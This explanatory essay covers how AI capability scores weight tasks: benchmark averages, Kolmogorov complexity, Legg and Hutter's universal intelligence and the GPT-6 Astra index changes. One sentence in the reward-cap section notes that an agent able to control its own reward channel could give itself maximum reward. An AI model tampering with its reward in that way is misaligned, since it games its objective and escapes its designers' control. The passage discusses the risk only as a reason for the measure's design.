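# Defining AI capability as performance over a population of tasks

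## Tasks, weights and program length

The capability of an artificial intelligence system is, roughly, what the system can get done. Researchers usually measure it by giving the system many tasks, marking each result and combining the marks into one score, such as the percentage of exam questions answered correctly. The score depends on the system and on the testers' earlier choices about which tasks to include, how much weight to give each one and what to accept as success. People who build benchmarks (fixed collections of test problems) mostly make these choices by hand. In the 2000s, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed a more mathematical approach, which starts from the infinite set of tasks that a computer could pose and uses the length of a computer program to set each task's weight. Benchmark averages and Legg and Hutter's measure are both instances of the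 same formula.

### Systems, tasks and scores

A *system* is whatever takes the test, such as a language model, a chess program or, in principle, a person. A *task* is a situation together with a rule for scoring what the system does in it. For example, a multiplication problem with a rule that gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else is a task. Running a simulated shop for a year is also a task, with the profit as the score. A task like this one, where the system acts over many steps, is usually called an *environment*.

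The system's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its next action based on what has happened so far. The choice can involve chance, so a policy generally assigns a probability to each available action. Legg and Hutter (2007) define it this way in *Universal Intelligence* and leave open what goes on inside the system. No test of behaviour can distinguish two systems that have the same policy.

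The worked example is a game in which a player calls the number of heads (none, one or two) before two tossed 50-cent coins settle. A correct call wins both coins and a wrong call wins nothing. With fair coins, a player who always calls "one" is right half the time, for an *expected score* of 50 cents a round, which is the probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes. Always calling "two" has an expected score of 25 cents. No single round pays either amount, since each pays a dollar or nothing. If the coins are biased, the player does better by keeping count of the results and changing the call, which is why the definition lets a policy depend on the whole history.

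Scoring gets harder when a task runs for a long time. Legg and Hutter imagine one system that quickly learns to get a reward of 0.9 at every step, and another that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps, their totals are about 90 and 36. After 1,000 steps, they are about 900 and 936. Which system scores higher depends on when the counting stops, so the scoring rule has to include a stopping point or a discount on later rewards.

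### The general formula

Write $V(p,t)$ for the expected score of policy $p$ on task $t$, and $w(t)$ for the weight of that task. The *aggregate score*, one number for the whole set of tasks, is then

$$C(p) = \sum_{t} w(t)\,V(p,t).$$

Suppose a system scores 0.9 on an arithmetic task and 0.3 on a translation task. If the tasks have equal weight, its aggregate score is 0.6. If arithmetic has a quarter of the weight and translation has the rest, the aggregate score is 0.45, although the system's performance on each task is unchanged.

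*AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) defines a system's average-case performance as a weighted average over tasks, with weights that form a probability distribution. A set of tasks with a weight on each is called a *task distribution*, and the weights normally sum to one. A plain average over 500 exam questions gives each question a weight of 1/500 and every other task a weight of zero, so leaving a task out is the same as giving it zero weight.

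Scores have to be comparable before anyone adds them up. If one task is scored from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second will dominate the total whatever the official weights are. Hernández-Orallo points out that this need not be a mistake, because if both scores are in euros, the larger task really is worth more. But most scores have no common unit, so someone has to normalise them, and the normalisation acts as a second, less visible set of weights.

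Instead of adding up the expected scores, an evaluator could take the lowest or the highest. A weighted average allows good marks on many easy tasks to make up for failure on a few hard ones, which the minimum doesn't. Hernández-Orallo notes that researchers often pick the problems on which they evaluate their own method, and the selection can be so biased that the average they publish is really a best case, closer to the maximum.

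### Estimating the sum from a finite test

A tester can run every task on a short list, but has to sample from a long or infinite list and estimate $C(p)$. The simplest method draws tasks at random, each with probability equal to its weight, and takes the unweighted average of the results. Applying the weights again when averaging would count them twice. With 100 independently drawn questions and 60% of the answers right, the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

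Hernández-Orallo prefers samples that force some variety. Running only the most heavily weighted tasks would cover more of the total weight with the same number of tests, but he says everyone can predict which tasks those are, and developers will specialise their systems on them. To get variety, a tester might sort the tasks into clusters of similar ones, take ten from each cluster, and multiply each cluster's result by the cluster's size, so that a cluster of 20 tasks doesn't count as much as a cluster of 110.

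A benchmark result can therefore refer to two quantities. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because its uncertainty includes the chance involved in which questions the builders selected. In NIST's comparison of language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, the evidence shows which model did better on the benchmark but doesn't settle which would do better on a new set of similar questions.

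### Kolmogorov complexity

Equal weights work for a finite list of tasks but not for an infinite one, because any positive weight repeated forever adds up to infinity, and a weight of zero makes the total zero. Some tasks therefore have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler tasks, which requires a measure of simplicity that applies to anything a computer can represent.

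The measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K$. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Choose a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can run any program, and call it the *reference machine*. (It does no harm to think of it as a programming language.) The complexity of a string $x$ of zeros and ones is the length in bits of the shortest program $q$ that makes the machine print $x$:

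$$K(x) = \min_q \{\,\text{length}(q) : U(q) = x\,\}.$$

Legg and Hutter explain it with two strings. One is a trillion zeros, which a short program can produce by looping a trillion times and printing a zero each time. In Python, `print("0"*10**12)` produces the string, apart from a final line break, in 17 characters, or 136 bits at eight bits a character. The other string is long and irregular and begins 111010110000010. If it really has no pattern, the program has to contain more or less the whole string, so a string of a trillion bits needs a program of about a trillion bits.

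Most strings are like the irregular one in that no program much shorter than the string prints it. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-20}$ programs shorter than $n-20$ bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

Tasks fit into the same scheme because one can write a task as a program that takes in the system's actions and returns observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter list all computable environments in a fixed order and define an environment's complexity, $K$, as the complexity of its position in the list. An environment that a short program can describe then has a low $K$. $K$ measures the length of the description, not how hard it is to do well in the environment.

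They give a task $t$ the weight $2^{-K(t)}$. Each additional bit of program length halves the weight, so a task of 110 bits counts for 1/1,024 as much as a task of 100 bits.

### Prefix-free programs

These weights are usable only if their sum is finite, which depends on how "program" is defined. If every string of bits were a valid program, there would be two one-bit programs with weight 1/2 each, four two-bit programs with weight 1/4 each, and so on. The weights at each length would add up to 1, and because there are infinitely many lengths, the total would be infinite.

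The remedy is to require that no valid program be the beginning of another. A set of strings with this property is called *prefix-free*. One way to get it is to end every program with an END command that can appear nowhere else, a convention *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) adopts. Another is to build the property into the machine. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) describes a machine that reads its input from left to right without backing up, and the program is whatever it has read by the time it halts. No program can then begin with another complete program, because the machine would have halted at the end of the shorter one.

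*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of the prefix-free set 0, 10, 110 and 111, whose weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 and sum to 1. The weights of a prefix-free set can never sum to more than 1, a result called *Kraft's inequality*. If the machine is fed the results of fair coin flips, the probability that they begin with a particular program of $l$ bits is $2^{-l}$, which is the program's weight. The same flips can't begin with two different programs from the set, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1.

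Different objects have different shortest programs, and those programs belong to a prefix-free set, so the weights $2^{-K}$ also sum to at most 1. The sum is less than 1 because longer programs that print the same objects take up some of the probability, so strictly speaking the weights are not a probability distribution. This doesn't affect comparisons between systems, because dividing every weight by the same total changes every aggregate score in the same proportion.

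This weighting is usually called the *universal distribution*. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that it is universal because, for any distribution a program can compute, it gives each object at least a fixed fraction of the weight that distribution does. The fraction is roughly $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the complexity of the other distribution in bits. For a distribution that takes 100 bits to describe, the fraction is less than one part in $10^{30}$, so the guarantee, though it always holds, can be extremely weak.

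### Changing the reference machine

A short program in one language may be a long one in another, so $K$ depends on the reference machine. The *invariance theorem* limits how much. Take two universal machines, $U$ and $U'$. Because $U'$ is universal, there is a program for it that imitates $U$, an interpreter, of some length $c$. Put the interpreter in front of any program for $U$ and the result runs on $U'$. So the shortest program on $U'$ is at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest on $U$, and the same argument works in the other direction with another interpreter. Taking $c$ as the longer of the two interpreters,

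$$|K_U(x) - K_{U'}(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The constant $c$ depends on the two machines and not on $x$, so for the trillion irregular bits, an interpreter of a few thousand bits makes a negligible difference. Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for any reasonable pair of machines. However, a shift of up to $c$ bits in $K$ changes the weight $2^{-K}$ by a factor of up to $2^c$, and they concede that the choice of machine can change which of two systems ranks higher.

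### Why nobody can compute K

We can't always find $K(x)$ by running every program up to about the length of $x$ and taking the shortest one that prints $x$. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) explains that some programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance (the halting problem). If a short program has run for a year without printing $x$, we may not be able to tell whether it ever will.

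That rules out only the obvious method, but a further argument rules out every method. Suppose a program of a million bits could compute $K$ for any string. A second program could use it to check all strings in order of length and print the first whose complexity is at least two million bits. Such strings exist, by the count above. The second program needs the million bits of the first and a little more for the search, so it is just over a million bits long. But no program shorter than two million bits can print that string, which is a contradiction. Bédard traces this kind of argument to Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" describes that number in 19 syllables.

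Upper bounds on $K(x)$ can still be computed. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a procedure that alternates among all programs, running a few steps of each at a time, and records the length of the shortest one so far that has printed $x$. This estimate never rises and eventually reaches $K(x)$, but in general no one can certify that it has. The length of any known program that prints a task $t$ therefore gives a lower bound on the task's weight, $2^{-K(t)}$.

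### Definition and test

The general formula becomes *universal intelligence*, Legg and Hutter's measure, when the weights are $2^{-K(t)}$ and the tasks are all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1. The measure assigns each system a definite number, but nobody can calculate that number exactly. Legg and Hutter call this the measure's main drawback, though they argue that it is no reason to change the definition, because a definition and a test serve different purposes.

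Legg and Hutter draw a comparison with randomness. Per Martin-Löf gave an exact definition of a random infinite sequence, which amounts to saying that no program can compress it significantly. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests, and a sequence that passes them all may still have a deeper pattern that they missed. Hutter mentions the digits of π as a troublesome case, because they look irregular but a short program generates them. Legg and Hutter would rather keep the exact definition and work on better tests than call a sequence random if it passes a standard set of them. Under that weaker definition, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passes every test, and it would have to count as random. Similarly, if "capable" means passing a benchmark, then a program that looks up the stored answers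 counts as capable.

The comparison seems right, though the two cases differ in how the tests go wrong. A search for patterns can err only by making a sequence look more random than it is. Finding a pattern that compresses the whole sequence proves that it isn't random, but finding none proves little. A capability score from a sample of tasks can be too high or too low, and a larger sample reduces only the sampling error. If the weights represent capability poorly, more testing gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

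## How a single score fixes a distribution of tasks

Many scores are published without stated weights because they are plain averages. A plain average still gives its components equal weight, and this can determine which system scores highest.

### Coding and dialogue

Suppose system A scores 0.80 on a coding benchmark and 0.50 on a dialogue benchmark, and system B scores 0.60 and 0.65. At equal weights A leads, by 0.65 to 0.625. Now give coding a weight of $w$ and dialogue the remaining $1-w$:

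$$C(A) = 0.50 + 0.30\,w, \qquad C(B) = 0.65 - 0.05\,w.$$

The two scores are equal at $w = 3/7$, or about 43%. If coding weighs less than that, B leads. So someone who mostly needs code and someone who mostly needs a conversation partner can both read the results correctly and choose different systems.

Suppose the tester lists the dialogue benchmark twice, perhaps under two names. The average of the three results is 0.60 for A and 0.633 for B, so B now leads. The duplicate listing has reduced the weight on coding to a third, even though no one decided that dialogue matters more.

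Partial duplicates are common, though exact ones are rare. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and found that results on some questions stayed correlated even after accounting for the abilities the questions were meant to measure. A total score can therefore mix general ability with repetition in unknown proportions. Averaging gives duplicates extra influence, though some other aggregation rules don't.

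### Where the weights hide

A tester with several benchmarks can average over benchmarks or over individual questions. If the coding benchmark has 100 questions and the dialogue benchmark has 400, pooling all 500 gives coding a weight of 20%, and B leads 0.64 to 0.56.

Averaging evaluation scores can weight tasks very differently from pooling all the questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, publishes an Intelligence Index that is a weighted average of nine evaluations in version 5.0.1. Accuracy on 3,000 knowledge questions has a weight of 10%, and so does a set of 40 physics problems, so one physics problem counts as much as 75 knowledge questions. If the company pooled the index's roughly 5,150 questions and tasks, the knowledge questions would have 58% of the weight and the physics problems less than 1%. Pooling would be hard to defend here, because the number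 of questions in an evaluation depends largely on how easy they are to write.

Within one benchmark, the weights cover the wording of questions as well as the choice of subjects. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe benchmark builders as drawing questions from an unstated distribution and then writing a single phrasing for each. Users would phrase the same question in many ways, and language models are sensitive to phrasing, but the benchmark puts all of a question's weight on its builder's wording.

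Rescaling a task's scores changes the task's effective weight. Replacing a score $s$ with $(s-a)/r$ divides every difference between systems by $r$, which affects the ranking exactly as dividing the task's weight by $r$ would. Suppose most systems score between 0.40 and 0.70 on dialogue, and the tester stretches that range to run from 0 to 1. A's 0.50 becomes 0.33 and B's 0.65 becomes 0.83. With equal weights on coding and dialogue after rescaling, B now leads by 0.72 to 0.57, but coding's weight in the original units is only 23%.

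Artificial Analysis has to choose how to convert results from AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects, into a score between 0 and 1 for its index. The results are Elo ratings, which, as in chess, score competitors by how they do against each other. The company subtracts 500 from each rating, divides by 2,000, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that gain without changing the published weight.

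Finally, testers drop benchmarks that are *saturated*, meaning that the best systems all score near the top. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* lists six models' results on GPQA Diamond, ranging from 92.6% to 96.0%. If the test had a weight of 10% in an index, it would separate the best of these models from the worst by about a third of a point. Dropping it hardly affects their order, but it moves weight onto tasks that the systems still fail, which lowers the scores and widens the gaps. If testers keep doing this, the index always covers what the current best systems can't yet do, and a score of 50 has little to do with whether a system can do half of any particular set of tasks.

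### GPT-6 Astra's fall from 61 to 53

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and listed its score as 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model 53 on version 4.3, which had changed the tasks and their weights.

| Model | v4.1.1 (OpenAI's listing) | v4.3 (Artificial Analysis) | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −13 |
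| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −14 |

All five scores fell, but Astra's fell least, which took it from fourth place in this group to a tie for first.

In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond as saturated and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents. In version 4.3, it replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, which covers office workflows across several business applications, and moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, in which the model completes tasks through a computer's command line. Together, the four new tests make up 40% of the weight in version 4.3.

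Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, grew from 0.3 points to 4 and then to 6. Some of this comes from the new Terminal-Bench, where Astra scored 19.2 percentage points higher than Sol. At a weight of 10%, that is worth 1.9 index points. Another two points come from a component that rewards models for not making up answers, where Astra's error rate was 51% and Sol's was 92%. That component was already in the older version at a slightly lower weight, so Astra must have been losing ground to Sol on other tests. One was GDPval-AA, a test of professional work on which Astra rated about 45 Elo points below Sol. GDPval-AA and the banking test seem to have made up the whole agents category in version 4.1, with 34% of the weight, but they had 15% between them in version 4.2.

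Artificial Analysis wanted harder, more realistic tasks and more tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. Private tests rose from 20% of the weight in version 4.1 to 45% in version 4.3. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a test's weight reflects how hard the test is to cheat on as well as how much its tasks matter.

The scores have since changed again, so a score on this index means little without its version number. Version 5.0 gave knowledge work, coding, science and general ability 25% each, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* puts the model at 57 on version 5.0.1. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 fell instead. It had 62 points in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), just above Astra's score on version 4.1.1, then 48 on version 4.3, and Artificial Analysis later listed it at 37.

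The category scores are more informative than the total. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka gives Mistral Large 4 a total of 26.0, based on scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. With different category weights, the same results could produce any total from 13.0 to 40.6. Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indexes for fields such as law and finance, each with its own weights.

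### Equal weight on every possible problem

One might hope to avoid choosing by giving every possible problem the same weight. David Wolpert and William Macready showed what happens then in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They consider a method that searches for high values of an unknown function $f$, defined on a finite set of points and taking finitely many possible values. The method picks a point, sees its value, and uses everything seen so far to pick a new point. Let $d$ be a sequence of values that a method might see in its first $m$ looks. For any two methods $a$ and $b$,

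$$\sum_f P(d \mid f,m,a) = \sum_f P(d \mid f,m,b),$$

where the sum runs over all possible functions. If performance depends only on the values found, the two methods therefore have the same average performance.

For example, three closed boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, and a player may open two of them to look for a 1. Opening the left box and then the middle one finds a 1 in six of the eight possible arrangements. Every other plan also succeeds in six, even if the second choice depends on what was in the first box. This is because, whatever the player has seen, any unopened box holds a 1 in exactly half of the arrangements still possible.

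The theorem holds only under certain conditions. It counts only looks at new points; if repeat looks count too, a method that keeps reopening the same box does worse. It ignores computing time, so a method that takes a year to choose a box ties with one that takes a second. Most importantly, it gives all functions equal weight. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley made this condition more precise in *The No Free Lunch and Problem Description Length* (2001). They showed that when the functions in a set have equal weight, all methods tie exactly when shuffling any function's values among the points always gives a function in the set. A set of smooth functions, in which nearby points have similar values, doesn't meet this condition, because most shuffles destroy the smoothness. On such a set, a method that searches near the good points it has already found can do better than one that avoids them.

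Equal weights are not neutral. Most functions, like most long strings, have no pattern that would shorten a list of their values. Equal weighting therefore puts nearly all the weight on problems where past observations don't help predict new ones, so a system gains nothing there by learning from experience. The theorem shows that, under its conditions, an average can rank one method above another only if it gives some problems more weight than others. It doesn't show that all methods are equally good in practice.

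### Win rates and Elo ratings

The claim that every aggregate fixes a distribution of tasks is exact for weighted averages. If task $t$ has weight $w(t)$, raising a system's score on it by 0.1 raises the system's aggregate by $0.1\,w(t)$, regardless of which system it is or which other systems are tested. Other ways of combining results don't have this property.

A *win rate* is the share of comparisons with other systems that a system wins. A beats B on coding and loses to B on dialogue, so they tie at 50%, regardless of the margins. If a third system scores 0.70 on coding and 0.40 on dialogue, A wins three of its four comparisons and B wins two, so A leads. If the third system instead scores 0.55 on both benchmarks, B wins three and A wins two. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other system is included, even when their own results and the list of tasks stay the same.

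The claim would hold if the score on each task were the share of rivals a system beats, and these scores were averaged with equal weights. But a system's score on a task would then depend on which rivals it was compared with. Elo ratings have a similar limit. *General capability*, a forum post about measurement scales, points out that they have a real meaning as chances of winning, but only against other competitors. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index, so that models added later can't change an older model's total.

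### Fitted scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Other evaluators fit a statistical model and report one of its parameters. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, assumes that a system of ability $\theta$ answers question $i$ correctly with probability

$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i\theta-b_i)}}.$$

Here $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_i$, its *discrimination*, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Jo and Wilson note that two systems with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. Suppose two questions have $b=0$, one with a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.5, and two systems each answer a different one correctly. The best-fitting ability is about 0.86 for the system that got the question with discrimination 2 right and −0.86 for the other. If the discriminations are known, the estimate depends on the answers only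 through the sum of the discriminations of the correctly answered questions, so the discriminations act as weights. If they are all equal, ranking systems by ability gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

However, the evaluator usually has to estimate the discriminations from the results of all the systems tested, so testing a different group of systems can produce different weights. Hardy and colleagues warn that many leaderboard entries are variants of a few base models, which biases the fitted structure towards those families.

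The research organisation Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index as a single scale built from 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the calculation fits a capability $C_m$ for each model and a difficulty $D_b$ for each benchmark. Epoch AI draws a logistic curve for each benchmark, some steeper than others. With $\alpha_b$ for the steepness, the expected score is

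$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. These definitions aren't viciously circular, because the calculation estimates capability and difficulty at the same time, and models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks. Two models can then get comparable scores even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

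The formula does not determine the units, since stretching or shifting $C$ and $D$ together and adjusting $\alpha$ gives the same predictions. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. *General capability* compares the result to IQ, where the modelling assumptions also determine the size of one point.

Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 110, and both have a steepness of 0.1 per index point. A model that goes from 150 to 160 should gain about 15 percentage points on the harder benchmark and only one on the easier. The easier one provides little information about models at this level but still helps place weaker ones, so Epoch AI doesn't have to drop it when it saturates. A comment on *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* makes the general point that a test item's precision varies with the test-taker's ability. Therefore, no single list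 of 41 weights describes the benchmarks' influence across all models.

The choice of benchmarks still matters, and Epoch AI has said it plans to let users define their own subset. The assumption that one number is enough also matters. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results and notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, which doesn't fit a single scale of difficulty. It refits the index with four abilities. This seems to describe the results better, but anyone who wants one number has to choose weights for the four abilities.

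### Worst cases and dominance

A tester who cares about reliability might report each system's lowest score. B then wins by 0.60 to 0.50, and listing dialogue twice changes neither score. The minimum is also the lowest weighted average that any choice of weights could give. A's lowest average comes from putting all the weight on dialogue, and B's from putting it all on coding. The tester therefore doesn't need to fix the weights, but the choice of tasks still matters a great deal, because one broken task that no system can pass gives every system a zero.

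Some averages also apply a worst-case rule within each task. A model gets credit for a GDP.pdf task only if its answer meets every criterion for that task, and Astra did this on 31% of its attempts. On AutomationBench-AA, where a model gets partial credit unless it breaks a rule about what it must leave alone, Astra scored 68.5%. It completed every objective without breaking such a rule on only 41.6% of the workflows.

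One system *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so dominance doesn't rank them. A system scoring 0.85 on coding and 0.70 on dialogue would dominate both and have the highest weighted average whatever the weights. But it would no longer dominate a system that did better on even one added task, and on a long list of varied tasks, few systems dominate another.

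Artificial Analysis uses the same idea to compare price with performance. On version 4.3 of its index, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53, but Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, so Astra dominated on those two measures. That result depends on the index's weights. On version 4.1.1, Fable 5.1 scored 4.5 points higher, so Astra could not have dominated it however low its price.

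## Universal intelligence as reward weighted by simplicity

Artificial Analysis replaces the tasks in its index as models become too good for them. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that new technology wouldn't make obsolete, so they included every task a computer can pose and weighted the tasks by program length. They started with a summary of psychologists' definitions: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The *agent* is the system being tested.

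### From rewards to a single number

Many agents can't follow instructions, and an agent with a built-in goal can pursue only that one. Legg and Hutter therefore use rewards to set goals, as an animal trainer does. In each cycle the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. An environment might send "cold" with a reward of 0, "warm" with 1 and "hot" with 0.3, and an agent does well there if it learns which actions lead to "warm". The environment gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history, just as a policy gives the probability of each action.

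An environment belongs to the class only if a program can calculate those probabilities. Coin tosses qualify because their odds are computable, even though the results are unpredictable. Without this limit, the class would contain uncountably many environments, most with no finite description. Legg and Hutter add that no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense.

An agent's value $V(p,t)$ is the total reward that policy $p$ can expect in environment $t$, and the class includes only environments where the total never exceeds 1. The infinite list of environments rules out equal weights, which is also why Legg and Hutter reject the argument that the no-free-lunch theorem makes their measure impossible. They choose $2^{-K(t)}$ by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, an appeal that *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial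 Superintelligence* (2025) rejects. With $E$ for the class of environments, the measure is

$$\Upsilon(p) = \sum_{t \in E} 2^{-K(t)}\,V(p,t).$$

Each environment adds at most its weight to the score, and the weights sum to less than 1, so every score is less than 1.

### Why they cap the total reward

If an agent can earn rewards forever, their sum may be infinite. The usual remedy multiplies $r_i$, the reward $i$ cycles ahead, by $\gamma^i$, where the *discount rate* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. It then divides the expected total by the sum of these factors:

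$$V_\gamma = \frac{\text{expected value of }\,(\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\dots)}{\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\dots}.$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 counts as 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and 0.004 if it is a hundred cycles away. The agent therefore has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

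*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) gives an example in which the ranking of two agents depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. In each cycle, an agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives its choice as the reward. A coin-flipper always chooses at random. A late starter chooses 0 for 100 cycles, then 1 until cycle 5,000, and then chooses at random. They tie when $\gamma^{100}$ is almost exactly 1/2, at a $\gamma$ of about 0.993, and the late starter scores higher when $\gamma$ is larger. Legg and Hutter didn't want a different intelligence measure for each $\gamma$. They considered weighting the reward in cycle $i$ by $1/i^2$, which makes an agent plan ahead in proportion to its age, but found it simpler to cap the total reward at 1.

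The cap moves the preference between early and late rewards into the environments. The choice game above pays out without limit, so it isn't in the class, but rescaled versions are. One version might halve the payment for a 1 with each cycle, which gives the coin-flipper half the available reward and the late starter almost nothing. Another might pay nothing for 100 cycles and then 1/4,900 for each 1 over the next 4,900, which gives the late starter all of the reward and the coin-flipper half. Both versions count, each with a weight set by its program length, so the choice of time horizon becomes part of the task distribution.

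Critics object that nothing in the universe caps reward. Legg and Hutter reply that the universe itself doesn't define rewards. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and issues rewards, but they include this system in the environment for convenience. They don't let the agent control it, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward. Some later authors restore the discount. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) includes it explicitly to make clear that the sum converges, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses one discount function for all environments.

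### Random actions, Deep Blue and a table learner

Legg and Hutter test the definition by checking whether it ranks some simple agents sensibly. They start with an agent that picks every action at random, which they expect to score lower than any other agent that isn't trying to fail. Its score is still above zero, because some environments give reward no matter what the agent does.

IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, plays chess extremely well, but if the shortest program for the chess environment were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add at most $2^{-1000}$ to its score. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low. The example shows that the measure rewards breadth, but it doesn't prove that Deep Blue's score is low. The formula needs an action for every possible history, and Deep Blue has no defined response to anything except chess, so its score depends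 on how someone defines its other responses.

The third agent keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action for each observation. It takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random action the other 10%. Legg and Hutter say it beats the random agent in almost all environments, and so has a higher score. It does better where one action always gives a higher reward than the others. But Legg and Hutter don't prove the general claim, and the next two environments they describe are both exceptions to it.

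### The alternating environment

In the first of these environments, the agent can go up or down, and its observations are always blank. In cycle $k$ it receives $2^{-k}$ if its last two actions differed and nothing if they were the same. The first possible payment comes in cycle 3, because the agent needs to have acted twice. The most it can earn is therefore

$$\frac{1}{8}+\frac{1}{16}+\frac{1}{32}+\dots = \frac{1}{4}.$$

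If an agent changes its action with probability $q$ in every cycle, its expected total is $q/4$.

The table learner can't see its own previous action, so it can only compare the average reward after "up" with the average after "down". Once it favours one action, it picks that action 95% of the time, because it chooses it on 90% of moves and picks it half the time on the 10% of moves that are random. It then changes action with probability $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05$, or 9.5%. The table of Legg and Hutter's fourth agent covers the last two actions, rewards and observations, so this agent can learn to do the opposite of what it did last.

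| Settled behaviour | Chance of changing action | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Always alternates | 100% | 0.250 |
| Longer memory, pattern learned | 95% | 0.238 |
| Random | 50% | 0.125 |
| Table learner with a favourite | 9.5% | 0.024 |
| Always repeats | 0% | 0 |

The longer memory is a clear advantage here, as Legg and Hutter say. However, the table learner does much worse than the random agent. It would still do much worse if it acted at random until its first reward and only then settled, because it would get about 0.09.

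These figures leave out most of the learning. Half of the reward in this environment comes in cycle 3, before any agent can learn from a reward. Suppose the agent with the longer memory earns rewards at the random agent's rate up to cycle 10, and then changes action 95% of the time. Its expected total is 0.1254, against 0.1250 for the random agent. With rewards concentrated this early, learning a pattern slowly adds almost nothing to an agent's total. Legg and Hutter point out that the measure tests how quickly an agent learns, although it ignores how much computing the agent uses.

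The argument also works only if the table ignores the size of past rewards. Every positive reward in this environment is a different power of two, so if the table recorded exact rewards, a situation that includes a positive reward would never recur, and the agent would have no record to consult after a success.

Legg and Hutter infer that an agent with a longer memory generally scores higher, because it can adapt to any regularity that an agent with a shorter memory can. It may take longer to adapt, since it has more entries to fill. The inference is plausible, but it assumes that the environments where the extra memory helps outweigh those where the delay hurts.

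### Looking ahead

The fifth agent chooses the action that maximises the estimated total of its next two rewards. Legg and Hutter illustrate the benefit with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in cycle $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing gives no reward, but in the next cycle the agent slides down whatever it does, and sliding in cycle $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k}$. Over two cycles, climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting twice.

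Agents that consider only the next reward tend to stay at the bottom, however long their memory is. If 10% of its moves are random, an agent that prefers resting climbs 5% of the time. The random agent climbs half the time and can expect about 2.7 times as much reward as the resting agent. The forward-looking agent climbs 95% of the time once it has learned the pattern, and can then expect nearly four times as much reward as the resting agent.

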